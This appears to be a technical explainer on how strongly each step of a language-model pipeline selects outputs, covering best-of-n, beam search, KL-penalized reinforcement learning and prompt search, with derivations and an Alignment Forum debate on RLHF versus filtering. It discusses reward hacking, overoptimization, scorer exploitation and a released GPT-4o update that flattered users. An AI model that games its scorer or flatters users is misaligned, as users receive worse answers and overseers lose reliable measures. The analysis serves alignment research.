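# Which steps of a language model pipeline select most strongly: best-of-n, reranking, beam search, reinforcement learning and prompt search

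## The steps that select, and how selection is measured

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. It writes by sampling from those probabilities one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so two people who ask the same question usually get different answers. The model's distribution over possible answers is called its policy. Developers rarely show users an unmodified sample from the first policy they train. They add steps that generate alternatives, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more common.

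Selection means making high-scoring outputs more likely. The base policy for a selecting step is the policy just before it. The scorer is whatever assigns the scores, which may be a second model trained on human ratings, a set of software tests, or a program that checks answers. Selection pressure is how strongly a step favours high-scoring outputs, and people measure it in several ways that do not agree.

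### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a user pastes in a cover letter and asks whether it is ready to send. A model that has only been through pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns to predict ordinary text, might reply with criticism, praise, or a second cover letter, since all of these follow such a request somewhere on the internet. No scorer has influenced the model yet. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company usually next trains the model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning.

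In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete attempts, or rollouts, at each training prompt. A scorer rates them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. This can require a lot of scoring. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the model wrote eight attempts per prompt, and training made about 200,000 calls to the checker for Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. The rollouts aren't needed after the update, but the changed weights remain in the model for everyone who uses it afterwards.

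No checker exists for tasks like giving advice on a cover letter, so developers train a reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a model that scores answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person will prefer. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. Adding ten points to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, because the predictions depend only on differences.

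The trained model then gets a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before every user's message. Developers can write it by hand or use prompt search, in which a program (often another language model) rewrites the instructions, tests each version on a batch of tasks and keeps the one with the best average score. This step produces only text and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so deleting the prompt undoes it completely.

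For the cover letter, the system may draw sixteen answers, score each one and show only the highest-scoring, which is best-of-n with n = 16. Reranking orders a given list of candidates by score and keeps the top one, wherever the list came from. When the list is n draws from a single policy, reranking and best-of-n are the same operation. Beam search selects many times while an answer is still being written. It might keep the four best-scoring openings, extend each in several ways, keep the four best results, and repeat until the answers are complete. None of these three methods changes the policy, so the next user starts from the same one, unless the developers save the winning answers and train on them, in which case the selection changes the weights.

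Each step starts from what the earlier ones produced. The base policy for best-of-n is the trained model with its optimized prompt, so even when n is small, the output can reflect a great deal of earlier selection.

### Selection that goes by other names

Other choices in the pipeline also fit the definition, though few people would call them optimization. An engineer saves checkpoints (copies of the weights) during training and ships the one with the best test results. A team drops a training example because its answer looks poor. Someone edits a line of the system prompt and keeps the edit because scores rise. There may be only two or three candidates, and teams usually keep no record of the rejected ones, so counts of samples or training steps omit them.

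In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much a model's accuracy can depend on which training run is kept. They trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2, an openly published language model, on arithmetic problems and assigned rewards by coin toss, so the rewards held no information about which answers were right. Across one set of sixteen runs, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 13.5% to an average of 18%, and the best run reached 80%. A developer who ran all sixteen and kept the best would have a model about 62 points more accurate than the average run, and could truthfully report that training had used no correct answers.

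Picking one of several finished runs conveys very little information about what the scorer counts as correct. Mao and colleagues prove that it conveys at most log₂ N bits for N runs, or four bits for sixteen. They add that this does not cap the improvement, since one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a useless one. They also used an earlier sweep of 1,224 runs to help choose their learning rate, and the bound does not cover that kind of selection.

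The decision to release a model is also a selection step. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before launch it checked test scores, which it treats "as a proxy" for usefulness, and ran a trial on a small share of users, where the measures include the same clicks. Both looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days. A launch decision is a single yes or no, so it adds almost nothing to the total amount of selection. But a trial that counts users' approval is a poor check on a model just trained on users' approval, because both steps favor the same behavior.

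### Goodhart's law

The proxy score is the number a pipeline optimizes. The true score is the quality people want or, in an experiment, an independent stand-in for it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, find a flaw in each common type of scorer. A reward model reduces many human preferences to one number and learns to reward features such as an authoritative tone. An AI judge passes on its own blind spots. A program that checks only final answers gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation.

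Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a call centre might rank its staff by calls closed per hour, as a proxy for the true score, problems solved. If the manager keeps the top half, service probably improves, because the slowest people go. If the manager keeps only the top closer out of two hundred, that person may well be someone who hangs up on difficult callers. The measure is the same in both cases, but the manager selects harder in the second.

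Overoptimization occurs when the proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) traced it for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A noisy scorer will overstate the gain from selection even while true quality is still rising. This is not overoptimization, because more selection still helps, though less than the score suggests.

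### KL divergence and its rivals

The usual yardstick for how far a step has moved a policy is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For each output, take the new probability divided by the base probability, and take the logarithm. Then average over the outputs of the new policy:

KL = Σ p_new(y) · log [ p_new(y) / p_base(y) ]

Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

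Suppose the base policy praises the cover letter a quarter of the time and criticizes it otherwise, and a selection step reverses those proportions. Praise becomes three times as likely, a log-ratio of ln 3 = 1.10, and criticism becomes a third as likely, a log-ratio of −1.10. Their average, weighted by the new proportions, is 0.75 × 1.10 − 0.25 × 1.10 = 0.55 nats, or 0.79 bits. If the step left only praise, the figure would be ln 4 = 1.39 nats, or exactly 2 bits. In real answers the log-ratios add up across tokens, so a shift too small to notice at any one word can total many nats over a page.

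KL divergence is one of four candidate measures of selection pressure:

- KL divergence gives the distance between the new policy and the base policy, whatever caused the move.
- Effective n is the number of draws at which best-of-n from the same base policy would match the step on some stated measure, such as the average score.
- Information taken from the scorer is the number of bits about the scorer's verdicts that the step can have absorbed, for instance at most one bit from each pass-or-fail grade.
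- Gain in proxy score is the average score after the step minus the average before it.

If the scorer gives praise 1 and criticism 0, the step that reversed the proportions has a gain of 0.5. Its effective n is about 5, because five draws have a 76% chance of including at least one with praise. If the step was best-of-5, it took at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits from the scorer for that answer. If it was reinforcement learning, it may have taken thousands of grades to produce the same shift. The measures can diverge even in this toy case. Going from 99% praise to 100% adds less than 0.1 nats of KL divergence and 0.01 to the average score, but it raises effective n from 16 to infinity, since no finite number of draws makes praise certain.

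With real models, the measures disagree enough to change which step looks strongest. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n, whose divergence they could compute from n alone. The two methods look much more alike when true score is plotted against proxy score. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare different methods. This is partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the score, which increases KL divergence without selecting for anything, and because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL divergence.

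Reinforcement learning looks like a weak selector when selection is measured in bits of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the common puzzle that pre-training gets a signal from every token, while reinforcement learning gets one number, often just pass or fail, at the end of a rollout that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that, at one bit per rollout, the entire training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero took in about 5.3 million bits, which is fewer than the adjustable numbers in even a small add-on to a model's weights. One bit is the most a pass/fail grade can carry, and a grade that comes out "pass" nine times in ten carries less than half a bit on average. Best-of-16 takes up to four bits from its scorer for every answer it serves, so after about 1.3 million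 answers it could have taken in more than that whole training run did, though no single answer would reflect more than four bits. Whether to count bits per answer or over a system's lifetime is a judgment call, and it can reverse the ranking of the two methods.

Gains in proxy score can be compared between two steps only when both use the same scorer and start from the same base policy, because reward-model scores have no fixed zero and vary between scorers.

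### Filtering or training?

This problem came up in a December 2022 dispute on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did not seem worse than gentler ways of getting useful answers, such as generating 100 outputs and having another model choose the best.

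A commenter, davidad, disagreed. Human raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive fabrication to a plain "I don't know". In text written by people, though, looking well reasoned and being coherent tend to go together, and a model that imitates such text inherits the link. Filtering chooses among outputs in which the link still holds, whereas training changes the process that writes the outputs and can make them look better reasoned without making them more coherent.

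Buck's answer was mathematical. Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty for KL divergence from the base policy. Ideally, training then multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(score/β), rescaled so the probabilities sum to one, where β is the weight on the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats this as updating a prior belief (the base policy) on evidence (the score). If training reaches this ideal, it only reweights answers the base policy might have written anyway, and Buck saw no general reason for that to break more links than best-of-n does. Which method does worse at a given score would depend on how the score and true quality vary together.

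Erik Jenner, another commenter, showed why the "if" matters with a simple counterexample. If you draw 1,000 pairs of two correlated quantities and keep the pair with the highest first value, which is the proxy score, its second value will probably be high too. If you instead shift the distribution so that a typical draw has an equally high first value, but leave the second quantity unchanged, the proxy score is the same but the second value is no higher than usual. Nobody in the exchange knew which kind of shift real training makes.

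Jenner had also doubted that the comparison was fair, since filtering might seem safer only because nobody filters hard enough to get answers that raters like as much as a trained model's. Sam Marks roughly estimated how much filtering that would take, using a toy model in which separate components compete to make an output true or persuasive. In this model, training for persuasiveness can give all control to a component that ignores truth, which filtering never does. But matching the trained model's persuasiveness by filtering takes a number of samples that grows like the exponential of the square of that component's average score. This number is the same quantity as effective n. Marks had little confidence in the example, partly because best-of-n also overoptimizes in practice and the toy model does not show why.

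A follow-up post, *Take 13*, argued against RLHF for current language models. It favoured training a model on text labelled with human ratings and then prompting it with a high rating, preferably one that people still regularly earn. It also attributed the problem to the highest-scoring policies, whichever method finds them. The commenter LawrenceC had made a similar point. Reinforcement learning regularly reaches sentences about 30 nats from the base policy, and searching that far by sampling would take about e³⁰, or 10¹³, draws for each answer. Nobody will ever filter that many samples, and LawrenceC did not think doing so would clearly be safe.

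## Theory: how far best-of-n, reranking and beam search can move the output

LawrenceC estimates that best-of-n needs 10¹³ draws to reach 30 nats of KL divergence, because the divergence grows slowly with n. This relation applies to systems that choose among finished answers. A system that chooses many times while writing a single answer can reach the same divergence with far fewer samples.

### Deriving the best-of-n formula

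We assume for now that no two answers get the same score. An answer's rank is the share of the base policy's answers that score below it, so an answer of rank 0.9 scores higher than 90% of what the base policy writes. The rank of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a density of 1 across that range.

Best-of-n keeps the highest of n ranks. The chance that all n fall below v is vⁿ, so the highest has density n·vⁿ⁻¹, the derivative of vⁿ. Since the base density is 1, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank v by n·vⁿ⁻¹. With n = 4, the best answer becomes four times as likely, the median answer half as likely, and an answer at rank 0.1 250 times less likely.

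Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the answers best-of-n returns gives the KL divergence:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·vⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·vⁿ⁻¹) dv = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log v)

The average of log v for the highest of n ranks is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If every winner were at the top of the scale, the KL divergence would be log n. Most winners are slightly lower, so the second term subtracts a correction that approaches one nat as n grows.

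| n | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence (bits) | Chance of outscoring a fresh base answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 94.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 99.998% |

Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 adds only 4.1 nats, because each doubling of n adds about 0.69 once n is large. Reaching LawrenceC's 30 nats would take about e³¹ draws, or 29 trillion.

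Because the factor n·vⁿ⁻¹ in this derivation never exceeds n, best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this cap to bound the damage a faulty scorer can do. If the base policy writes a particular fabrication once in a million answers, best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times in a million, whatever its score. The cap holds for any scorer and any way of choosing, with or without ties, because an answer must appear among the n draws to be chosen, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability.

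### Why the formula is only an upper bound

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n can overstate the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model, although many papers have treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a model that has two equally likely outputs and a scorer that prefers one of them. As n grows, the probability that best-of-n returns the preferred output rises from 1/2 towards 1. Because that probability can at most double, the KL divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps rising with n, so the amount by which it overstates the divergence has no limit.

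The derivation treats rank as continuous, but an answer with base probability p covers an interval of width p on the rank scale. The factor n·vⁿ⁻¹ rises across that interval, but every point in it produces the same text, so only the factor's average over the interval affects the output. Averaging can lower the KL divergence but never raise it. Beirami and colleagues prove this for each interval and add up the results, which shows that the formula is an upper bound.

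*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same bound from the data processing inequality, which states that passing two distributions through the same process cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Here, the process turns a rank into a text. The proof also covers scorers that give several answers the same score. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that such ties are common when the score is the share of software tests a program passes, so formulas based on continuous ranks are only approximate there.

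The correction matters more for short answers than for long ones. If no single answer has a base probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. If the most likely reply to the cover-letter question has a probability of one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats even at n = 1,000, which is negligible. But when Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 9B model for the capital of France, using the model's own log-probability as the score, the formula was already loose at around 20 draws.

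Their better estimator needs one extra number, the base probability p of the answer that won. The model can supply this. The estimator treats the winner as the best answer available, covering the ranks from 1 − p to 1, and uses the continuous formula only below that interval:

KL ≈ (1 − p)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − p) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] · log([1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]/p)

This estimate reduces to the old formula when n·p is tiny and levels off at log(1/p) when n·p is large. In the coin-toss example, log(1/p) is 0.69 nats, which is the correct value. The winner changes from run to run, so the estimate needs averaging over several runs. It never exceeds the old formula, and Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true value. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of randomly generated cases support it.

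The correction makes best-of-n look more efficient, because any chart that plots its gains against the old formula places it too far from the base policy.

### How much selection best-of-n gets for its distance

The last column of the table shows the win rate, the chance that a selected answer outscores a fresh answer from the base policy. Without ties, the fresh answer and the n draws are all equally likely to score highest, so the win rate is n/(n + 1). Ties count as half a win and lower the rate. In the coin-toss example, it never exceeds 75%.

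Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, calculated the highest win rate that any policy could reach at a given KL divergence. The ideal policy reweights answers as ideal KL-penalized training does, but uses rank instead of score. The factor is exp(c · rank), where c increases with the KL budget. At the 0.19 nats of best-of-2, their formula gives the ideal policy a win rate of 67.6%, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. This gap is the largest at any n. At n = 4, the ideal policy's win rate is 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for best-of-4.

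So no training method can beat best-of-n by as much as one percentage point of win rate at the same KL divergence. This is why *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) and other papers train models to imitate the best-of-n distribution, which avoids drawing n answers every time. But the scorer determines the win rate here, so if it rates bad answers highly, best-of-n selects them with near-perfect efficiency. KL divergence can also miss side effects. When Gui and colleagues trained models with two common preference-based methods to win rates like those of their best-of-n imitator, average response length nearly doubled in some cases, and estimated KL divergence tracked such changes poorly.

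Best-of-n does less well if the goal is a high average score, because ranks ignore how large the differences are. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) has a small example with three outputs. Their probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and their scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, so the rarest output is worth far more than the others. Best-of-n stays visibly below the best average score possible for its KL divergence until n reaches about 50. (The paper's remedy is to choose among the draws at random, with better odds for higher scores.)

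*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that best-of-n gives the same distribution as the policy with the highest average score for its KL budget exactly when the base policy's scores have a fixed maximum and become exponentially rarer the further they fall below it. There is no particular reason to expect real scores to follow this pattern.

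In theory, the mismatch matters less for long outputs. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proved that the two distributions converge, per token, when tokens are independent. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended this to tokens that depend on recent context, provided the score is a sum of local scores. But in both proofs n grows exponentially with the length of the answer. At a budget of 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token answer would need e²⁰ draws, or about 485 million, which is too many to sample in practice.

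A pipeline can also keep drawing answers until one reaches a set score. If a share w of base answers qualifies, this takes 1/w draws on average, and the KL divergence is log(1/w). When a quarter of answers qualify, the average is four draws, the same number as best-of-4, but the KL divergence is 1.39 nats instead of 0.64 and the win rate is 87.5% instead of 80%. The stopping rule therefore selects more strongly for the same average number of draws, but it achieves a lower win rate than best-of-n for a similar KL divergence. Best-of-10 wins 91% of the time at 1.40 nats. Beirami and colleagues, who derived these results, leave open how best to balance the number of draws against KL divergence.

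### Reranking a mixed list

Reranking n independent draws from one model with one prompt is best-of-n, so the results above apply. The calculation changes when the candidates come from different models or prompts. Suppose a system takes one answer from a weak model and one from a strong model, and the strong model's answer always scores higher. The natural base policy uses each model half the time. The reranker always picks the strong model's answer, which doubles the probability of everything the strong model writes relative to the base policy. The KL divergence is therefore ln 2 = 0.69 nats, more than three times the maximum of 0.19 nats that the formula gives for two draws.

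The formula fails because the system always takes exactly one answer from each model. If it tossed a coin to choose the model for each draw, the two draws would be independent samples from the average policy, and the formula would hold. The n-fold cap holds either way, so KL divergence from the average policy is at most log n. The same bound holds when one model is given several system prompts, since each prompt produces its own policy. It also holds when a model writes five alternatives in a single reply and tries to make them differ, which makes the draws depend on each other.

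Selection from a mixed list has no such cap when measured against the weak model alone. The strong model may write answers that the weak one would produce once in a trillion attempts, and a reranker choosing between two candidates can show those answers to every user. Anyone who reports the selection pressure of a mixed list therefore has to say which base policy they measured from.

### Selecting at every step

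Suppose the system writes an answer in 24 steps of equal length. At each step it draws four continuations from the model, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from there. In total, it generates as much text as four full answers.

KL divergence obeys a chain rule: the total for a sequence is the divergence at the first step, plus the average divergence at the second step given the first, and so on to the end. Each step here is a best-of-4 choice and can contribute up to 0.64 nats. Over 24 steps that comes to

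24 × 0.636 = 15.3 nats

To get 15.3 nats from a single choice among complete answers, n must satisfy log n − (n − 1)/n = 15.3, which gives about 12 million. Choosing among four candidates at each step reaches the same distance while sampling only as much text as four complete answers. Beirami and colleagues prove that, in general, the KL divergence is at most the average number of steps times the best-of-n value for one step. With 48 steps and four candidates at each, the limit is 30.5 nats, slightly more than the distance LawrenceC attributed to reinforcement learning, and the amount of text sampled is still no more than four complete answers.

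Stepwise selection needs fewer samples than selection among complete answers because it can keep a good step without every other step turning out well in the same draw. Suppose an answer has 24 independent steps, each equally likely to be good or bad. The best of four continuations is good 15 times in 16, so stepwise selection averages 22.5 good steps. A complete answer drawn in one go has 22 or more good steps about once in 56,000 attempts. For answers made of independent parts, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that the number of whole-answer draws needed for a fixed gain in average score grows exponentially with the number of parts.

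The 15.3 nats is a maximum, and reaching it depends on three assumptions:

- No ties: the four continuations must differ, both in text and in score. In the good-or-bad case, ties cut the divergence to 0.46 nats per step and 11.0 in total. If a step is a single token to which the model gives a probability of 0.99, all four draws will be identical 96% of the time, and there is usually nothing to choose between.
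- Independent draws: each step needs four fresh samples from the model, given the text so far.
- One path kept: the system commits to the winner and drops the other three before it goes on.

A large KL divergence also doesn't ensure a high final score. The scorer has to rate 96 unfinished pieces instead of four finished answers, and its score for an opening may be a poor predictor of the final score. If those early scores didn't predict the final score at all, the KL divergence could still reach 15.3 nats, but the effective n measured by final score would be 1. In practice, the saving looks modest compared with the theoretical one. Beirami and colleagues report that stepwise selection generally matches the reward of whole-answer selection, at a similar KL divergence, with n about ten times smaller.

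Stepwise selection raises the limit on how much more likely an individual answer can become by much more than the KL divergence suggests. A single choice among 12 million can make an answer at most 12 million times as likely. In the stepwise system, a text whose every piece scores very highly can become four times as likely at each of 24 steps, for a total factor of 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion. The stepwise limit is the relevant one for the risk of a rare output that exploits the scorer.

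### When the beam keeps several paths

If the beam keeps four paths and extends each in four ways, the paths compete with one another and often share the same opening. A path that survives a step is therefore not the best of four independent draws, so multiplying 0.64 by the number of steps is not justified.

A cruder bound survives, by counting. Pick any complete answer and follow its opening through the search. At each step, every surviving copy of that opening gets four chances to continue in the right way, so the expected number of copies grows by at most four times the model's probability for the next piece. Discarding paths can only reduce the count. If the first step draws 16 candidates to fill the beam, the final answer can be at most 4 × 4²⁴ times as likely as under the base policy. Taking logarithms,

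KL ≤ log 4 + 24 · log 4 = 34.7 nats

This limit holds with any scorer and any pattern of ties, but it is loose. When the system keeps one path, the same counting argument gives 33.3 nats, while the chain rule gives 15.3. The true figure for a four-path beam depends on how the scorer treats related paths and could be well below 34.7 nats. The four-path beam also requires four times as much sampling, about 16 full answers.

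Beam search can drop a good opening even when the beam is wide and the scorer makes no mistakes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) considers a score that correctly gives the average reward the base policy would earn from each opening. An opening that leads to a few excellent answers and many poor ones has a low average, so the beam drops it. In the paper's example, an answer has H steps, and any beam of up to 2^(H/2 − 1) paths has discarded every path with the better first step by the halfway point. With 24 steps, even a beam of 2,048 paths fails. If the score instead gave the best reward reachable from each opening, beam search would find the best answer with a single path.

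### Classical beam search

Beam search is older than reward models, and its classical form scores text only by the model's own probability. At each step, it considers the possible next tokens instead of sampling a few, and keeps the most probable partial texts. With a beam width of one, it is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

KL divergence is hard to interpret for beam search. Classical beam search is deterministic, barring exact ties, so it returns the same text every time, and its KL divergence from the base policy is log(1/p), where p is the base probability of that text. For a 200-token answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.7, this is 200 × 0.357, or about 71 nats, more than twice the limit for the four-path beam above. Nearly all of that comes from removing randomness. Turning off random sampling produces a KL divergence of similar size, even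 when the user isn't trying to get better answers.

The KL divergence also usually falls as the beam widens, even though the search for probable text becomes more extensive. This is because a wider beam usually finds a more probable text, which raises p and lowers log(1/p). Wide beams can make the text measurably worse, but the KL divergence can't be used to detect when a beam has become too wide.

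## Theory: how far reinforcement learning and prompt search can move the output

Best-of-n and beam search choose among texts that the base policy generates, so the number of draws limits how much more likely they can make an answer. Reinforcement learning and prompt search change the policy itself, so a single draw can then give a user a heavily selected answer. The penalty on KL divergence, if the developers set one, and the amount of information the scores provide limit how far these steps can move the output.

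### The best policy for a given penalty

Write KL(p ‖ q) for the KL divergence of a policy p from a policy q. With the usual penalty, training looks for the policy p that maximizes

average score of p − β · KL(p ‖ p_base)

where β is the weight on the penalty. The ideal result, which Buck relied on in the dispute over filtering and training, is called the tilted policy:

p_tilt(y) = p_base(y) · exp(score(y)/β) / Z

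The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In the cover-letter example, the base policy produces praise 25% of the time. Praise scores 1 and criticism scores 0. With β = 0.455, exp(1/β) is 9, so praise gets a weight of 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 and criticism gets 0.75, which means the tilted policy produces praise 75% of the time.

To see that no policy does better, take the logarithm of p/p_tilt and average it over the answers of any policy p:

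KL(p ‖ p_tilt) = KL(p ‖ p_base) − (average score of p)/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

average score of p − β · KL(p ‖ p_base) = β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p_tilt)

The term β · log Z is the same for every policy. KL divergence is zero when two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so the tilted policy is the single best one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that the equation also gives every other policy's shortfall, which is β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy.

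The formula is much older than language models. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces it through control theory and statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Developers can set a KL budget instead of a penalty. Mroueh notes that the best policy then has the same form, with β chosen so that the KL divergence equals the budget. Tilting therefore gives the highest average score possible for a given KL divergence.

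β itself is a poor measure of selection pressure, because its effect depends on the base policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works this out for scorers that only pass or fail an answer. A 90% pass rate requires β = 0.23 if the base policy passes 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. The KL divergence needed to raise a pass rate from a to μ is

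KL = μ · log(μ/a) + (1 − μ) · log((1 − μ)/(1 − a))

No method can raise the behaviour's rate from a to μ with a smaller KL divergence from the original model than this. The minimum rises to log(1/a) as μ approaches 100%, which is 9.2 nats for a behaviour that starts at 1 in 10,000. A system that redraws until an answer passes reaches that same divergence.

### How much score a nat can buy

Suppose the scores of the base policy's answers follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ. Then no policy at a KL divergence of K nats can raise the average score by more than σ√(2K). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove this in a few lines, and the equation above leads to the same place. Measure scores from the base average and write t for 1/β. Since KL(p ‖ p_tilt) can't be negative,

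t · gain ≤ K + log(average of exp(t · score) over base answers)

For a bell curve the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, and the limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the right-hand side is smallest. Each of its two terms then equals σ√(K/2), so the limit is σ√(2K).

The tilted policy reaches this limit exactly. Multiplying a normal distribution of scores by exp(t · score) and renormalizing raises its mean by tσ² and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence from the original distribution is t²σ²/2 nats.

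Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. The ideal policy at the same divergence gains 3.4σ, while best-of-1,000 gains about 3.2σ. The highest of n draws rises so slowly with n that best-of-n needs roughly 2,000 draws to gain 3.4σ. The ideal policy's effective n, measured by average score, is therefore about 2,000.

The square root also means that each extra nat raises the ceiling by less. The first nat raises it by 1.41σ and the thirtieth by 0.13σ. At the 30 nats that LawrenceC attributed to reinforcement learning, the ceiling is 7.7σ. Sampling would need on the order of 100 trillion draws per answer to reach that level.

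Mroueh shows that the bound holds whenever extreme scores under the base policy are no more common than they would be under a bell curve with that σ, and that no training algorithm can exceed it. The bound also limits how far the average score can fall. If the true score meets the same condition, a policy 2 nats from the base can't lower its average by more than 2σ, however bad the proxy is.

The upper limit on the gain is higher when the scores have heavier tails. For one common family of heavier-tailed distributions, Mroueh's bound has an extra term, c · K, which grows in direct proportion to the KL divergence. If c is half of σ, 30 nats could allow a gain of up to about 23σ instead of 7.7σ. A scorer that occasionally gives extremely high scores therefore leaves much more room for selection than one whose scores cluster around the middle, whether or not the answers deserve those high scores.

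### Why training can miss the optimum

Buck's argument assumed that training reaches the tilted policy, and Erik Jenner doubted the assumption. There are good reasons for doubt.

The tilted policy assigns a probability to every possible text, and a neural network may have no setting of its weights that produces those probabilities. Korbak and colleagues already described training as a search for the closest policy the network can represent. Dymetman shows how different that policy can be from the tilted one, using a toy model that writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The scorer passes a sequence if its first and last symbols match, which happens in about 35% of the base policy's sequences. The trained model chooses its last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't copy the first.

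With β = 0.1, the tilted policy would keep all nine passing sequences in their original proportions and be about 1.05 nats from the base. Exact training instead put 97% of the probability on the single sequence 0, 0, 0. If a sequence starts with a typical base probability of 1 in 27, a policy that writes nothing else is 3.3 nats from the base. The pass rate is nearly the same in both cases, but the second policy has moved three times as far and lost its variety. Dymetman's informal explanation is that a network can learn to repeat one good answer more easily than it can learn to keep many in the right proportions, and that a weak penalty lets the pass rate outweigh everything else.

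Even a network that can represent the optimum may take far too long to reach it. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study REINFORCE, the basic method behind the training algorithms PPO and GRPO. They construct a case with one prompt in which the base policy gives the best answer at least one time in six. During training, the average score rises steadily but the probability of the best answer collapses. The number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as the target gets closer to the best score. This happens even without sampling noise, and a KL penalty towards the base policy doesn't prevent it.

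This happens because REINFORCE learns from the answers the current policy writes. In the simplest version, where each answer has its own adjustable weight, an update changes that weight in proportion to the answer's current probability times the difference between its score and the average score. A common, fairly good answer can therefore gain weight faster than a rare, excellent one, and the weight of a very rare answer hardly changes. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it always samples from the base policy. If one in six of the base policy's answers is the best possible, sixteen samples will include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

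Huang and colleagues prove that, for a class of simplified models, the problem can be fixed by periodically resetting the reference for the KL penalty to the latest policy. A strong penalty then keeps each round of training short and stable, while the policy can still move as far as necessary over many rounds. They point to DeepSeek's training methods as an example of such resets. The drawback for anyone who wants to cap selection is that, after a reset, the penalty measures distance from a policy that has already moved, so nothing keeps the model near the original base policy.

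Some developers use no penalty. With a pass-or-fail scorer, the objective then gives the same value to a model that repeats one correct answer and a model that gives every correct answer in natural proportions. Which one training produces depends on the algorithm and on when the developers stop it. The tilted policy is best read as showing the least KL divergence needed to reach a given score, and real training can produce much more divergence for the same score.

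### Bits taken from the scorer

The information that training can take from the scorer depends on how often the policy succeeds. If it passes with probability a, the average information in a pass-or-fail grade is

−a · log₂ a − (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a) bits

This reaches its maximum of one bit at a pass rate of 50% and shrinks quickly when success is rare:

| Pass rate | Bits per rollout | Rollouts needed per bit | Bits from being shown the one right answer |
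|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 | 6.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 680 | 13.3 |

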